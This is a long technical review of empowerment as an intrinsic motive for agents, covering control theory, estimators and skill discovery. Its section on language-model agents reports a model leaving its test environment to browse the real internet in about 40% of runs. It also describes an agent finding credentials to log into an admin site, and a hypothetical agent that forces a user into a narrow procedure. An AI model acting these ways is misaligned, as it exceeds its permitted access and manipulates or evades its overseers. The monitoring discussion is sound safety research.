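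The experimenters tested whether a robot could find a useful context by itself. A Sony robot dog lay on a desk and tilted its head to a random angle every two seconds, while a sensor in its head measured the distance to whatever was in front. After every 200 actions they put a book in front of it for 100 actions, recording 1,000 actions in all. Depending on how finely they divided the angles and distances, empowerment was between 0.52 and 2.03 bits without a context, and between 0.61 and 2.15 bits for a robot that was told about the book. They then evolved a two-state memory to maximize empowerment. Where knowing about the book made a real difference, the memory usually came close to the same gain, using only the robot's own actions and readings. However, the book was the only thing that changed, so there was little else for the memory to detect.

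In all these experiments, empowerment is calculated as if the agent chose its whole sequence of actions beforehand and carried it out without observing anything along the way. This is called open-loop empowerment. For example, suppose a revolving door lets a walker out on the north or south side of a street with equal probability. On one side the library is to her left and the café to her right, and on the other side they are reversed. If she must choose which way to turn before she enters the door, she reaches the library half the time whichever way she chooses, so her two-step empowerment is zero. If she can look before she turns, she can go to whichever she likes.

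Closed-loop empowerment lets later actions depend on earlier readings. Ordinary mutual information will not do here, because it would also count the influence of the readings on the actions, as it does with rain and umbrellas. Capdepuy used directed information instead, which the information theorist James Massey had introduced in 1990:

I(A₁…Aₙ → S₁…Sₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Sᵢ | S₁…Sᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n. Each term is the information that the actions so far give about the current reading, beyond what the earlier readings already gave. For the walker, the first term is zero, because nothing she does affects which side she comes out on. The second is 1 bit, because once the side is known, her turn determines where she ends up.

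*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) compares the two definitions. Klyubin's maximizes the mutual information between action sequences fixed in advance and the last sensor reading. Capdepuy's maximizes the directed information from actions to the whole series of readings, over all policies, including those that react to earlier readings. The two can differ even for an agent that never reacts, because Capdepuy's also counts the agent's effect on the readings before the last.

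Salge and colleagues expected feedback to make little difference in most settings and to take far more computation, and Capdepuy left it out of the rest of his thesis. In a deterministic world, an agent that knows its starting state can plan a route to any reachable state in advance, so observing along the way doesn't let it reach any more states. Their expectation is much less likely to hold when random events happen early, as they do for the walker.

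## Empowerment beside controllability, predictive information and free energy (2008–2026)

Engineers had a mathematical theory of control about 45 years before Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment. Researchers in robotics, neuroscience and physics have proposed other motives for agents without a task. Agents that follow these ideas can end up in very different states, even though short descriptions of the ideas sound alike.

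### Controllability

The standard model in control theory is a linear system. Its state x is a list of numbers, and at each step

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ

where u is the control, the matrix A describes how the system moves by itself, and the matrix B describes how the control enters it. The system is controllable if some sequence of controls can take it from any state to any other. Rudolf Kalman showed around 1960 that a system with n numbers in its state is controllable exactly when the matrix [B, AB, …, Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. This means that controls at different times push the state in n independent directions.

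The state of a cart on a frictionless track is its position and velocity. At each step the position changes by the current velocity, and then a push changes the velocity. If the cart starts at rest at position 0 and receives pushes u₁ and u₂, it ends at position u₁ with velocity u₁ + u₂. The agent can give both numbers any value, so the cart is controllable. If we add a second cart that the agent cannot push, the state has four numbers and the system fails Kalman's test for controllability, although the agent can do everything it could do before. A single cart passes the test even if it is so heavy that pushes barely move it.

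The controllability Gramian gives more than a yes or no:

W = Σ Aᵏ B Bᵀ (Aᵀ)ᵏ

The sum runs over k from 0 to one less than the horizon, and ᵀ marks the transpose. If W has an inverse, the least energy that takes the system from rest at zero to state x is xᵀW⁻¹x, where energy is the sum of the squared pushes. For the cart over two steps, the rows of W are (1, 1) and (1, 2). Reaching position 1 at velocity 1 takes energy 1, for a single push. Stopping at position 1 takes energy 2, because the agent also has to brake.

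To compute the cart's empowerment, we have to add noise to the reading and limit the agent's energy. Salge and colleagues explain that if the agent could choose a push to infinitely many decimal places and read the result without error, a single push could carry infinitely many bits. With unlimited force, it could also spread its outcomes so far apart that the noise wouldn't matter. Salge and colleagues limited the average squared action because this makes the problem solvable, and they expect other limits to suit real motors better.

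Let M be the matrix that turns a sequence of actions into the final state. A singular value decomposition splits M into separate channels, and the singular value σᵢ is the strength of channel i. If the noise has variance 1 in every direction, empowerment is

E = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ² Pᵢ)

where the energies Pᵢ add up to the budget P. The squares σᵢ² are also the eigenvalues of W, so the matrix that fixes the energy cost of reaching each state also fixes the agent's empowerment. Both Salge and colleagues and Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues (2023), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems*, print the formula with σᵢ where σᵢ² belongs.

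The cart has a strong channel with σ² = 2.618 and a weak one with σ² = 0.382. Two pushes in the same direction use the strong channel and leave the cart far away and moving fast. Two opposing pushes use the weak channel and leave the cart to one side, moving back toward its start. Water-filling divides the energy P between the channels as if it were water poured into a tank. The tank's floor is at height 1/σᵢ² under channel i, which is 0.382 for the strong channel and 2.618 for the weak one. Each channel gets energy equal to the depth of water above its part of the floor.

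With a budget of 2, the water doesn't reach the higher part of the floor, so the agent puts everything into the strong channel and has 1.32 bits of empowerment. With a budget of 10, the water settles at a height of 6.5, the strong channel gets 6.12 and the weak one 3.88, and empowerment is 2.70 bits. Kalman's test gives the same result for both budgets.

In a linear system, M is the same wherever the system starts, so an agent that seeks highly empowered states would have no reason to move the cart. Empowerment varied between states for the 2008 pole-balancing controller only because the effect of a push on a pole depends on the pole's angle.

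A longer horizon doesn't always add much empowerment. Tiomkin, Polani and Tishby (2017), in *Control Capacity of Partially Observable Dynamic Systems in Continuous Time*, found in their example that capacity stops growing as the control signal gets longer, because the effect of early inputs fades. Suppose a room loses half its extra warmth every hour, the occupant has a total energy budget of 3 for heating and cooling, and the thermometer's error has variance 1. The occupant's empowerment is 1 bit over one hour, 1.12 bits over two, and never more than 1.16 bits. A designer normally has to pick the horizon, but here the room's rate of heat loss suggests one.

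### An agent in front of a noisy screen

Three other principles also give an agent something to pursue when nobody has set it a task. William Bialek, Ilya Nemenman and Naftali Tishby studied predictive information in 2001. It is the mutual information between past and future sensations:

I(S_past ; S_future) = H(S_future) − H(S_future | S_past)

Predictive information is high when sensations vary a lot and earlier ones help to predict later ones. It is zero if nothing ever changes or if everything changes at random. Nihat Ay and co-authors proposed in 2008 that robots should act to maximise it.

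The neuroscientist Karl Friston proposed that living things minimise free energy:

F = average over q of [ log q(w) − log p(s, w) ]

Here s is what the agent senses, q(w) is its belief about the hidden causes w, and p(s, w) is its model of which causes and sensations go together. F is never lower than the surprise, −log p(s), and equals it when the agent's belief about the causes is exactly what its model implies. An agent can reduce F by revising its beliefs or by acting so that it senses what its model makes likely. Active inference is the theory of how it does both. The model p can also contain preferences, and *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (Chen and Prokopenko, 2024) treats this as the difference between active inference and purely internal motives.

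Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed causal entropic forces in 2013:

force at x = T ∇S(x, τ)

S(x, τ) is the entropy of the paths the system might follow from state x over the next τ seconds, and T sets the strength of the force. The force pushes the system towards states with a greater variety of possible futures.

To see how these principles differ, suppose an agent must choose one of three booths and stay there, receiving one reading per second. In the first booth, a screen shows one of eight patterns of static, picked at random each second. In the second, a screen cycles through eight other pictures in a fixed order. Neither screen has controls. The third booth has a lamp with a working switch.

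| bits | static | fixed cycle | lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| empowerment, one step | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| predictive information, one step | 0 | 3 | 0 or 1, depending on behaviour |
| average surprise, for an agent that expects a lit lamp | 5.09 | 5.09 | 1, if it leaves the lamp on |
| entropy of a ten-second path | 30 | 0 | 10, if it sets the switch at random |

An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the lamp, while one that maximises predictive information chooses the fixed cycle, which it can only watch. If the second agent had to stay with the lamp, it should flip the switch every second, because each reading would then predict the next. Setting the switch by tossing a coin would use the switch's full capacity but give no predictive information.

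The free-energy row depends on the agent's model, which here gives a lit lamp probability ½ and divides the rest equally among the other 17 readings. An agent whose model gave static a high probability would choose the static. Critics have asked why an agent that avoids surprise doesn't shut itself in a dark room. The usual reply is that an animal's model includes expectations of light and food. That reply is reasonable, but it means the explanation comes from the model rather than from the formula alone.

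Causal entropic forces favour the static, where the agent controls none of the 30 bits. They also reverse empowerment's ranking of the two rooms. If the occupant pulls each lever equally often, the outcomes have an entropy of 1 bit in room A and 1.585 bits in room B. In room B, 0.663 bits are her empowerment and 0.922 come from the unreliable wiring. Room B would still score 1.585 if the wiring decayed until the levers did nothing useful.

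Salge and colleagues also point out that empowerment, unlike curiosity, gives an agent no reason to explore further once it has found a highly empowered state, even if it knows little about the rest of its world. They therefore treat empowerment as a complement to motives for exploration.

Chen and Prokopenko compared several of these measures in simulations of the Ising model, a standard model of magnetism in which each site on a grid points up or down. They used a 50 by 50 grid and treated a site as an agent that senses how far its four neighbours agree with it, then flips or stays the same. They varied the coupling, which sets how strongly a site tends to align with its neighbours, and ran 100 simulations of 20 million steps each.

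A site has 1 bit of empowerment if flipping would change what it senses, and none if its neighbours are split two against two. Average empowerment was therefore highest at strong coupling, when almost all the sites point the same way, although the sites rarely use this control because they hardly ever flip. Predictive information was highest at weaker coupling and fell nearly to zero at strong coupling. Chen and Prokopenko used only one part of free energy, the uncertainty about a site's sensations given the state of the whole grid, and this was lowest at strong coupling. Because the sites did not choose the coupling, the result compares where the measures are highest or lowest but does not show what agents pursuing them would learn to do.

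Other agents can also add noise to an agent's channel. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026), each agent did its own water-filling, treating the others' actions as noise, and the agents repeated this until none could gain by changing its plan. With two pendulums joined by a tendon, the stronger agent dominated, but agents of about equal strength cooperated. A simulated flock of 125 agents, each pursuing its own empowerment, split into two bands heading in opposite directions.

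### Sensitivity, plasticity and energy

Tiomkin and colleagues found that several of these quantities share a common form in systems where the agent's pushes are weak. The agent acts for some number of steps, waits, and then observes one or more states. How much information its actions can carry depends on how sensitive those later states are to each push. If the agent acts throughout and observes the final state, the result is ordinary empowerment. If it acts once and observes the whole path, the result is a version of causal entropic forces that leaves out any variety the agent did not cause. If it acts once and observes a single state in the distant future, the result is related to the Lyapunov exponents, which measure how fast nearby paths move apart.

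They tested all three on a simulated pendulum that hung straight down, with a motor limited to 1 newton-metre, so the agent had to swing the pendulum back and forth to build up energy. With a horizon of half a second and no reward, the three versions brought it upright after about 13, 10 and 10 seconds and kept it there. The ordinary version also balanced a double pendulum and a pole on a cart.

This explains why agents that seek empowerment go to unstable places such as the top of a swing, where a small push makes a large difference. A random disturbance makes a large difference there too. In the approximation that Tiomkin and colleagues used, the effects of random torques grow by the same factor as the effects of the agent's own, and sensitive states score higher only because the noise in the final reading doesn't grow. An agent with a perfect sensor would score the same in almost every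 state.

Empowerment measures an agent's influence on its surroundings. Abel and colleagues use "plasticity" for the extent to which observations can shape what the agent does. In their formalism, the agent and its environment each receive the symbols the other produces, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

They also extended a conservation law for directed information. For the actions and observations that actually occur, the law is

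I(A₁…Aₙ ; O₁…Oₙ) = I(actions → observations) + I(observations → actions)

where the last term counts only observations that come before the action in question. Suppose that an agent and its environment exchange one bit each way for ten turns, and that the agent goes first. If the agent tosses a coin for each action and the environment copies it, 10 bits flow outward and none inward. If the environment tosses the coins and the agent copies them, 9 bits flow inward, because the agent's first action comes too early, and none outward. The two flows together can never exceed 10 bits. Abel and colleagues conclude that a designer may have to trade one against the other. They also suggest, as a speculation, that a system is an agent if and only if it has some of both.

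Neither good prediction nor control guarantees the other. In the working draft *Prediction and Empowerment*, Csaky (2026) constructed cases where the two differ by arbitrarily many bits. An agent can identify every hidden fact and be unable to change anything, or have a lot of control and learn nothing. It can also predict perfectly by overwriting what it was supposed to predict. For example, someone who paints a face-down card red can say what colour it is without learning what it was before. Csaky's own example is a language agent that makes a user's next answer predictable by forcing the user into a narrow procedure, without working out what the user wanted.

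An agent that maximises empowerment can also spend its effort on a distractor, such as a panel of switches connected to nothing that matters. Csaky proposes counting a controllable variable only if changing it would give the agent information about a chosen target or affect its task reward. This would exclude the panel, but it requires somebody to choose the target, and Klyubin and his co-authors wanted a measure that needed no task. Csaky's tests are small, exactly solvable problems, so they show that these failures can happen but give little evidence of how often they do.

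The Gramian gives the energy needed to reach a state, but the empowerment measures so far only cap the agent's energy and don't count how much it uses. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (Takahashi and Hayashi, 2026) proposed reporting empowerment per joule, the capacity from an agent's actions to its sensors over a fixed horizon divided by the expected energy use. It also proposed a ratio for learning, the bits about its environment that an agent newly stores per joule. Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum amount of heat for erasing a bit, limits this second ratio to about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule at room temperature, far beyond what any existing hardware achieves. The limit applies only if the total includes the energy used to prepare blank memory, since an agent that receives memory already blank can fill it while giving off almost no heat.

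The ratio for control depends on the energy budget. The cart's agent gets 0.66 bits per unit of energy with a budget of 2 and 0.27 with a budget of 10, because each extra unit of energy adds less than the one before. Takahashi and Hayashi therefore use the whole curve of empowerment against energy. They also require reports to state whether the energy figure is the agent's total consumption or only the extra energy for acting. If only the extra energy counted, a control that took no more energy to use than to leave alone would have an infinite number of bits per joule.

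## Estimating empowerment in continuous and high-dimensional worlds (2011–2026)

The calculation for room B used a table of three levers and three end states. A robot's world doesn't fit in a table, because positions and speeds vary continuously and the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon. A robot in unfamiliar surroundings also doesn't know the probabilities needed to fill in the table. Researchers have therefore replaced the exact calculation with estimates, which can be far too low, far too high or, in some cases, negative.

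### Sampled outcomes and learned dynamics

In a continuous world, empowerment is not very informative unless the sensor readings are noisy. With a perfect sensor, every action sequence would lead to a different outcome, so nearly every state would get the same score.

In *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, Jung, Polani and Stone (2011) added random noise to every outcome, which can represent the limited precision of a motor or a sensor. The amount of noise has a large effect on the empowerment. Suppose one push leaves a cart 1 cm to the left of a mark and another leaves it 1 cm to the right. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 cm, the empowerment is 1 bit. It falls to 0.49 bits with a standard deviation of 1 cm and to 0.08 bits with 3 cm. Jung and colleagues had no principled way to set the noise level and chose it by trial and error for each task.

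One method keeps the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm but estimates each action sequence's score from 200 random outcomes instead of summing over all possible sensor readings. This requires computing the likelihood of every sampled outcome under every sequence. With five possible actions and three steps, there are 125 sequences and about 3 million likelihoods per state. With five steps, there are about 2 billion likelihoods.

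When the agent didn't know the dynamics, it learned them with Gaussian process regression, which predicts a value and its uncertainty. To look several steps ahead, Jung and colleagues fed the average prediction back into the model without its uncertainty. This understates the spread of outcomes, so action sequences look easier to tell apart than they are and the empowerment estimate is too high. They considered the error negligible over three to five steps.

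They first tested agents that knew the dynamics and always moved to the next state with the highest empowerment:

- **Pendulum.** The motor was too weak to lift the pole directly. An agent looking three steps ahead swung it back and forth, brought it upright and kept it there, almost exactly as an optimal controller with that goal would have done.
- **Bicycle.** A fallen bicycle has zero empowerment. The agent kept it upright for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting positions. In one pair of mirror-image starts, it balanced the bicycle from one and fell from the other. This was a sampling error, and it disappeared when they drew more samples.
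- **Acrobot.** This is a two-link robot like a gymnast on a high bar, with a motor only at the hips. The agent swung it up into a handstand and held it there.

The handstand is weaker evidence than it looks, because the agent's set of actions by itself raised empowerment there. The agent could apply full torque in either direction or take a "balance" action, which engineers had derived for the handstand position. Away from that position, the balance action behaved like one of the other two, so the agent had three different actions near the handstand and effectively two elsewhere.

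In a second test on the pendulum, the agent had to learn the dynamics during the test. It assigned the maximum possible empowerment to states where its model was very uncertain, which led it to explore them. It settled into its final behaviour after 3 episodes of 500 steps. RMAX, a standard algorithm that also learns a model but optimises an explicit cost, needed between 23 and 165 episodes, depending on how finely it divided the state space. RMAX eventually did better on that cost. Part of the difference in speed comes from the models, since the agent's Gaussian processes generalise from a few samples, while RMAX had to visit every cell of its grid.

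### Guessing the action from its result

Jung and colleagues still had to list every action sequence, which is hopeless for a body with many joints. David Barber and Felix Agakov had published a way around this in 2003. For a fixed starting state, let A be the action sequence and S′ the outcome:

I(A; S′) = H(A) − H(A | S′) = H(A) + E[log₂ p(a | s′)]

E[log₂ p(a | s′)] − E[log₂ q(a | s′)] = E[KL(p(· | s′) ‖ q(· | s′))] ≥ 0

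I(A; S′) ≥ H(A) + E[log₂ q(a | s′)]

Here p(a | s′) is the true probability that action a came before outcome s′, and q(a | s′) is any guess at it. E is the average over the actions taken and their outcomes. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is never negative, so the third line is a lower bound on the mutual information. The gap between them is the average divergence in the second line.

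Shakir Mohamed and Danilo Rezende applied this bound to empowerment in 2015. Their method, VIM, trains a neural network called a decoder to infer which action sequence led to an observed outcome (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *Scaling Empowered Agents*). Training the decoder requires only examples of actions and their results, not the probability of every outcome under every action. VIM also adjusts the distribution of actions to raise the same bound.

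In room B, an occupant who pulls each lever equally often has 0.663 bits. The bound depends on how likely the decoder thinks it is that an end state came from its own lever:

| decoder's probability | lower bound (bits) |
|---|---|
| 1/3 (untrained) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.385 |
| 0.8 (correct) | 0.663 |
| 0.98 | 0.233 |
| 0.998 | −0.411 |

The bound can be arbitrarily loose. If an overconfident decoder is wrong one time in five, each error lowers the bound further as the decoder's confidence grows. The bound can also rank two rooms in the wrong order. If the decoder has learned room B perfectly and has learned nothing about room A, the bound is 0.663 bits for room B and zero for room A, though room A's true value is 1 bit.

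Even a perfect decoder underestimates empowerment if the actions are badly distributed. Jung and colleagues give the example of 100 actions, 99 of which have the same result. Choosing among them uniformly at random gives a mutual information of only 0.08 bits, but the agent has two distinguishable options, so its empowerment is 1 bit. The inequality also holds only for the true average. A decoder that has memorised its training examples predicts them too well, so the estimate can be too high unless it is computed on new examples.

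In 2021, Ruihan Zhao and co-authors introduced LatentGCE, which learns a representation in which an outcome is approximately a matrix times the action sequence, plus Gaussian noise. The water-filling used earlier for the cart then gives the capacity, and because the problem is convex, the calculation can't get stuck at a local optimum. But the result is exact only for the approximate model, so it can overestimate or underestimate the true capacity. *Scaling Empowered Agents* points out that the model also needs examples of many different action sequences in highly empowered regions, and these become harder to collect as the number of dimensions grows.

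### Telling true futures from decoys

Contrastive estimators train a network to pick the outcome that followed an action from a set that also includes outcomes of other actions, rather than reconstruct the action. The network's score for an outcome approaches the logarithm of the factor by which the action changed that outcome's probability, and the average of this logarithm is the mutual information between actions and outcomes.

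Estimates from the most common version, InfoNCE, can never exceed the logarithm of the number of candidates it compares. Garg, Myers and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, tested a version that keeps the outcome fixed and compares the true action with seven decoy actions, which limits the estimate to 3 bits. An agent that can bring about 16 distinguishable outcomes and one that can bring about 1,000 would both score at most 3 bits. The Donsker–Varadhan bound doesn't have this limit, but it includes an average of exponentials, which a few extreme samples can dominate. In Garg and colleagues' tests, its estimates were virtually unbounded.

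Another group of estimators uses the successor representation, which records how much of its future an agent following a given policy will spend in each state, with later steps counting for less. It obeys a version of the Bellman equation, so an agent can learn it from individual steps, even if all of them were taken under a different policy.

### Measuring a state by the skills available from it

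Three papers of October 2026, by overlapping groups of researchers, treat the channel's input as a choice of skill. A skill here is one policy from a collection, and it can react to events along the way. The walker who chooses between library and café before entering the revolving door has two skills, even though she can't plan her turns in advance. The output is the state at a random later time. Empowerment is the most information the choice of skill can provide about that state, over all possible collections of skills, while effective empowerment is the information a particular collection provides.

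Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that this quantity is a radius. Each policy gives a distribution of where the agent will spend its time, and the distributions available from one starting state form a region. The state's empowerment is the radius of that region, measured by divergence instead of ordinary distance. Empowerment also corresponds to the average time an agent saves in reaching future states by committing to a skill. Earlier work had found that empowered states tend to be central, as in the 2005 maze, but had not proved a general connection.

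They also asked whether an agent in a highly empowered state will do well when it is later given a task. In a world with finitely many states, empowerment sets a lower bound on how much the agent can adapt, provided that the possible reward functions are spread evenly in all directions. If they are spread unevenly, an empowered state may allow no adaptation at all. In a continuous world, a state can have unlimited empowerment and still allow almost no adaptation, even if empowerment is estimated perfectly. For example, a robot that can hold its finger in any of 1,000 positions a hair's breadth apart, and sense which one it is in, has about 10 bits of empowerment, but hardly any task depends on the difference between those positions.

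*Scaling Empowered Agents* describes an algorithm called SEE, which trains one policy to carry out skills and another to seek empowered states. A classifier learns to identify the agent's skill from a starting state and a later state. The skill policy earns a reward when the classifier succeeds, and its expected reward from a state is a lower bound on the empowerment there. The second policy moves to states where this bound is high.

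The classifier can pick up on trivial differences. When a simulated four-legged "ant" had to control all 42 numbers that describe its body and a ball, one version of SEE learned tiny movements that the classifier could tell apart, so the mutual information was high even though the behaviour was trivial. Restricting the form of the classifier and changing what it conditions on helped. Someone still has to choose what counts, as in Csaky's proposal. In Craftax-Classic, a game of survival and crafting, the researchers counted only control over the agent's inventory, because otherwise a skill that lowered the agent's own health would count as control.

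High mutual information can mean little, so Ji, Lin and colleagues also measured behaviour directly. SEE's ant went to the centre of its arena, where it has the most room to move. When they counted only control over the ball, the ant went to the ball instead. The VIM and LatentGCE ants mostly stood still, and when the LatentGCE ant kicked the ball, it kicked it into a corner. In Craftax-Classic, SEE's agent reached 7 to 8 of 22 achievements, compared with about 5.5 for the best earlier method that explored without external rewards.

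SEE requires acting in the world, whereas Garg and colleagues estimated empowerment from recorded data alone. Their algorithm applies the Bellman equation to recorded steps to learn where each of 50 skills would lead. It adjusts the skills to make their futures easier to tell apart, with a penalty for straying from the recorded actions. Estimated empowerment was highest at the junctions of a maze and close to the ball, and collapsed at the entrance to a teleporter with a random exit. In a block-moving task, it fell while the gripper held the block in the air, because opening the gripper would have dropped the block.

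These maps match intuition, but the check is only qualitative because nobody can calculate the true values in such worlds. As a practical test, Garg and colleagues gave other agents a bonus for reaching states with high estimates. After they tuned the size of the bonus for each combination of task and dataset, it helped on five of the nine combinations and made no clear difference on the rest.

The penalty for straying from the data can make empowerment look lower than it is. In one dataset, nearly every recorded run near the ball showed the ant dribbling it. With a penalty ten times larger than the one that worked, the map showed low empowerment exactly at the ball, where it should have been highest. Estimating the empowerment of room A from records in which everybody pulled the first lever would produce a similar error.

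An older approach instead overestimated empowerment when Garg and colleagues adapted it to recorded data. It learned labels for recorded outcomes and then measured how much the labels revealed about the outcomes. Its estimates reached their maximum almost everywhere, probably because it contained no policy. For example, the exits of a random teleporter can be labelled perfectly even if an agent can't choose which one it comes out of.

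### Language-model agents

A language model agent reads and writes text, and two different sentences can describe the same situation. A method that counts distinct observations would treat "the agent is at x=2, y=1" and "the agent stands at (2, 1)" as two outcomes. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, use a pretrained language model to convert each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. They then train two contrastive scores. One measures how well the current observation predicts a later one, and the other measures how well the current observation and action together predict it. They estimate effective empowerment as the average difference between the two scores over recorded runs.

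The EELMA algorithm's estimates had a rank correlation of between 0.80 and 0.94 with the true empowerment on text versions of a small grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where the true values can be calculated from the underlying states. After another model paraphrased the observations, estimates from counting were off by 0.302 bits on the grid, while EELMA's were off by only 0.048 bits.

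Song and colleagues proposed the estimate as a task-free stand-in for general ability. In the two games it closely followed the agents' average reward. When they removed the instruction to reason step by step, effective empowerment on the grid fell from 0.19 bits to 0.01, and rewards fell too. They also tested four models released in 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a set of imitation websites. The correlation with reward was 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, though each figure rests on only four models. There was no relationship on the shopping site, possibly because the difficulty there was reasoning about prices. With all four sites combined, the correlation was a modest 0.39, but still higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited.

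In some tests, high scores did not go with high success rates. On the imitation Reddit, Qwen2.5-32B scored high but had a poor success rate, because in about 40% of its runs it left the test environment and browsed the real internet. Song and colleagues count this score as artificially inflated, but it would be a useful warning to anyone checking whether an agent is exceeding its bounds. In a customer-service test in an online shop, smaller models scored higher than better ones because they invented many invalid commands, which produced many different error messages.

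Song and colleagues also looked for moments when an agent gains access to something. They changed a shop's administration site so that the agent had to find a username and password and log in, with no reward for doing so. GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Averaged by run, typing valid credentials scored 0.268 bits and typing invalid ones scored −0.094. The difference was clear for passwords but not statistically significant for usernames, which had only 22 invalid examples. The result is promising for monitoring, but the comparison covers only typing into login boxes, so it doesn't give the false alarm rate of a monitor that scans everything an agent does.

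Mutual information can't be negative, so the figure of −0.094 must be an estimation error. EELMA subtracts one estimate from another, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that some bias can remain after the subtraction. Each estimate is trained on a lower bound, but the difference between two lower bounds isn't a lower bound. If the subtracted estimate, which leaves out the action, is too low, the result can be too high.

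### Lower bounds as warnings

If a true lower bound on an AI system's influence is 5 bits, the system has at least that much. But a low bound doesn't rule out high influence, since a poor decoder, a short line-up or a narrow dataset can all produce a low value. The bound can also be low because the agent, like Morriss's parked car, has abilities it doesn't use. If an agent knows a password but never types it, its effective empowerment leaves out everything behind the login page.

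The risk is different when the estimate measures people's power. A lower bound that stays high is reassuring, but a low one may only mean that the estimate is bad. Disempowerment is harder to detect because it is the difference between a person's power now and at some baseline. If the decoder has improved since the baseline, her estimated empowerment could rise even though her real empowerment fell.

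Upper bounds on empowerment would be safer for monitoring an AI system, but the easy ones are too loose. An agent's empowerment can't exceed log₂ of the number of its action sequences, which rules out almost nothing for a language model that can write any text. Jung and colleagues' rule assumes maximum empowerment in unfamiliar states until there is data to the contrary, so it at least errs toward overestimating, as a warning system should. They adopted it to make an agent explore. In a monitor, it would set off alarms wherever data was lacking, which for a new AI system would be nearly everywhere at first.

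## Empowerment as a motive for learning agents, and the discovery of skills (2015–2026)

A learning agent needs rewards, but in many worlds they come too rarely to learn from. An agent that has to find a key, carry it through a maze and open a door earns nothing until it has done all of this by accident. One remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent computes for itself. Belikov's *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires such a reward to depend only on what the agent observes during its lifetime, not on hidden facts about its world. The idea comes from psychology, where, according to *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), intrinsic and extrinsic motivation are distinguished by the kind of stimulus that moves a person to act. From 2015 onwards, neural networks could estimate empowerment, so researchers could use it as an intrinsic reward.

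### Having options and using them

Empowerment can be used as a reward in two ways, which lead to different behaviour. In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji and colleagues compare the first to a hiker who climbs to a peak and stays there, and the second to a hiker who sets off down one of the trails.

Suppose four trails lead down from the peak, each to a valley with no way back up. The hiker can also stay where she is, so the peak has a one-step empowerment of log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, and the valleys have zero. An agent rewarded with the empowerment of its current state will climb to the peak and stay there, receiving 2.32 bits at every step. Since it always takes the same action, its effective empowerment is zero.

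The other reward is effective empowerment itself, the information that the agent's actions actually carry. Belikov gives it for a single action a that takes the agent from state s to state s′:

r = log₂ q(a | s, s′) − log₂ π(a | s)

Here π is the probability that the agent's policy gave to the action it chose, and q is the probability that a trained network gives to that action after seeing the result. An agent that always stays on the peak gets log₂ 1 − log₂ 1 = 0. An agent that picks among the five options at random gets 2.32 bits, but four times in five its first choice takes it to a valley, where it has no options left.

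Conditioning on the current state matters. If an agent always turns left in one room and right in another, its actions and its location share a lot of information, even though it never varies what it does in either room.

### Learning skills that can be told apart

An option is useful to an agent only if the agent can learn to take it. Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) therefore argued in *Variational Intrinsic Control* that an agent should seek the states where it expects to have the most control after learning, and that it first has to discover what it can do. Training an agent to discover what it can do is called skill discovery.

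Most methods train one policy π(a | s, z) with an extra input z, the skill. The agent draws a skill from a distribution p(z) and follows it for a while. The skill should determine which states the agent visits, so the aim is to maximise

I(Z; S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) = E[log₂ p(z | s) − log₂ p(z)]

Nobody knows p(z | s), the true probability that the agent was using skill z when it reached state s. A network called a discriminator replaces it with a guess, q(z | s), which can only lower the average, as with the decoders used to estimate empowerment. The quantity inside the average then becomes the reward:

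r = log₂ q(z | s) − log₂ p(z)

With four equally likely skills, the agent's reward in a state is 2 bits if the discriminator gives the right skill a probability of 1, zero if it gives 1/4, the same as chance, and −2 bits if it gives 1/16. The agent gets the most reward in states that its other skills don't visit.

Gregor and colleagues' method, VIC, scores only the state in which a skill ends:

1. From its starting state, the agent draws a skill from a distribution that it learns as it goes.
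2. It follows the skill until the skill's own policy chooses to stop.
3. The discriminator sees the starting and final states and adjusts its guess towards the skill that the agent really used.
4. The agent receives the reward above and uses it to improve the skill.
5. It raises the probability of drawing that skill again if the reward was high, and starts the next skill from where it stopped.

In a grid world where a random push disturbed one step in five, VIC learned 30 skills that went to different places. A harder grid had a square area laid out like a chessboard, with a corridor outside. On one colour the agent could safely move only left or right, and on the other only up or down. Any other action sent it to a corner from which it rarely escaped, and even correct moves sometimes failed. An agent that fixes its moves in advance soon loses track of which colour it is on, so open-loop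 empowerment in the square was low. It fell as the sequences grew from one step to six, so an agent that maximised it would wait in the corridor. With VIC's skills, which respond to each new state, the agent crossed the square safely.

VIC also has a version without explicit labels for its skills. According to *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020), randomness in the environment biases this version's reward and makes the agent converge on suboptimal skills.

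Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, found another problem in VIC. The agent draws its most distinctive skills more often, so only those get practice, and on a simulated two-legged runner VIC soon used only a handful. Their method, DIAYN, draws all skills equally often and pays the reward at every state instead of only the last. Its full objective also rewards acting at random:

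I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S) = H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z)

The subtracted term keeps the agent from distinguishing skills by actions that change nothing, such as gripping a cup harder without moving it. The randomness bonus pushes skills apart, because a skill that acts randomly near another will be mistaken for it.

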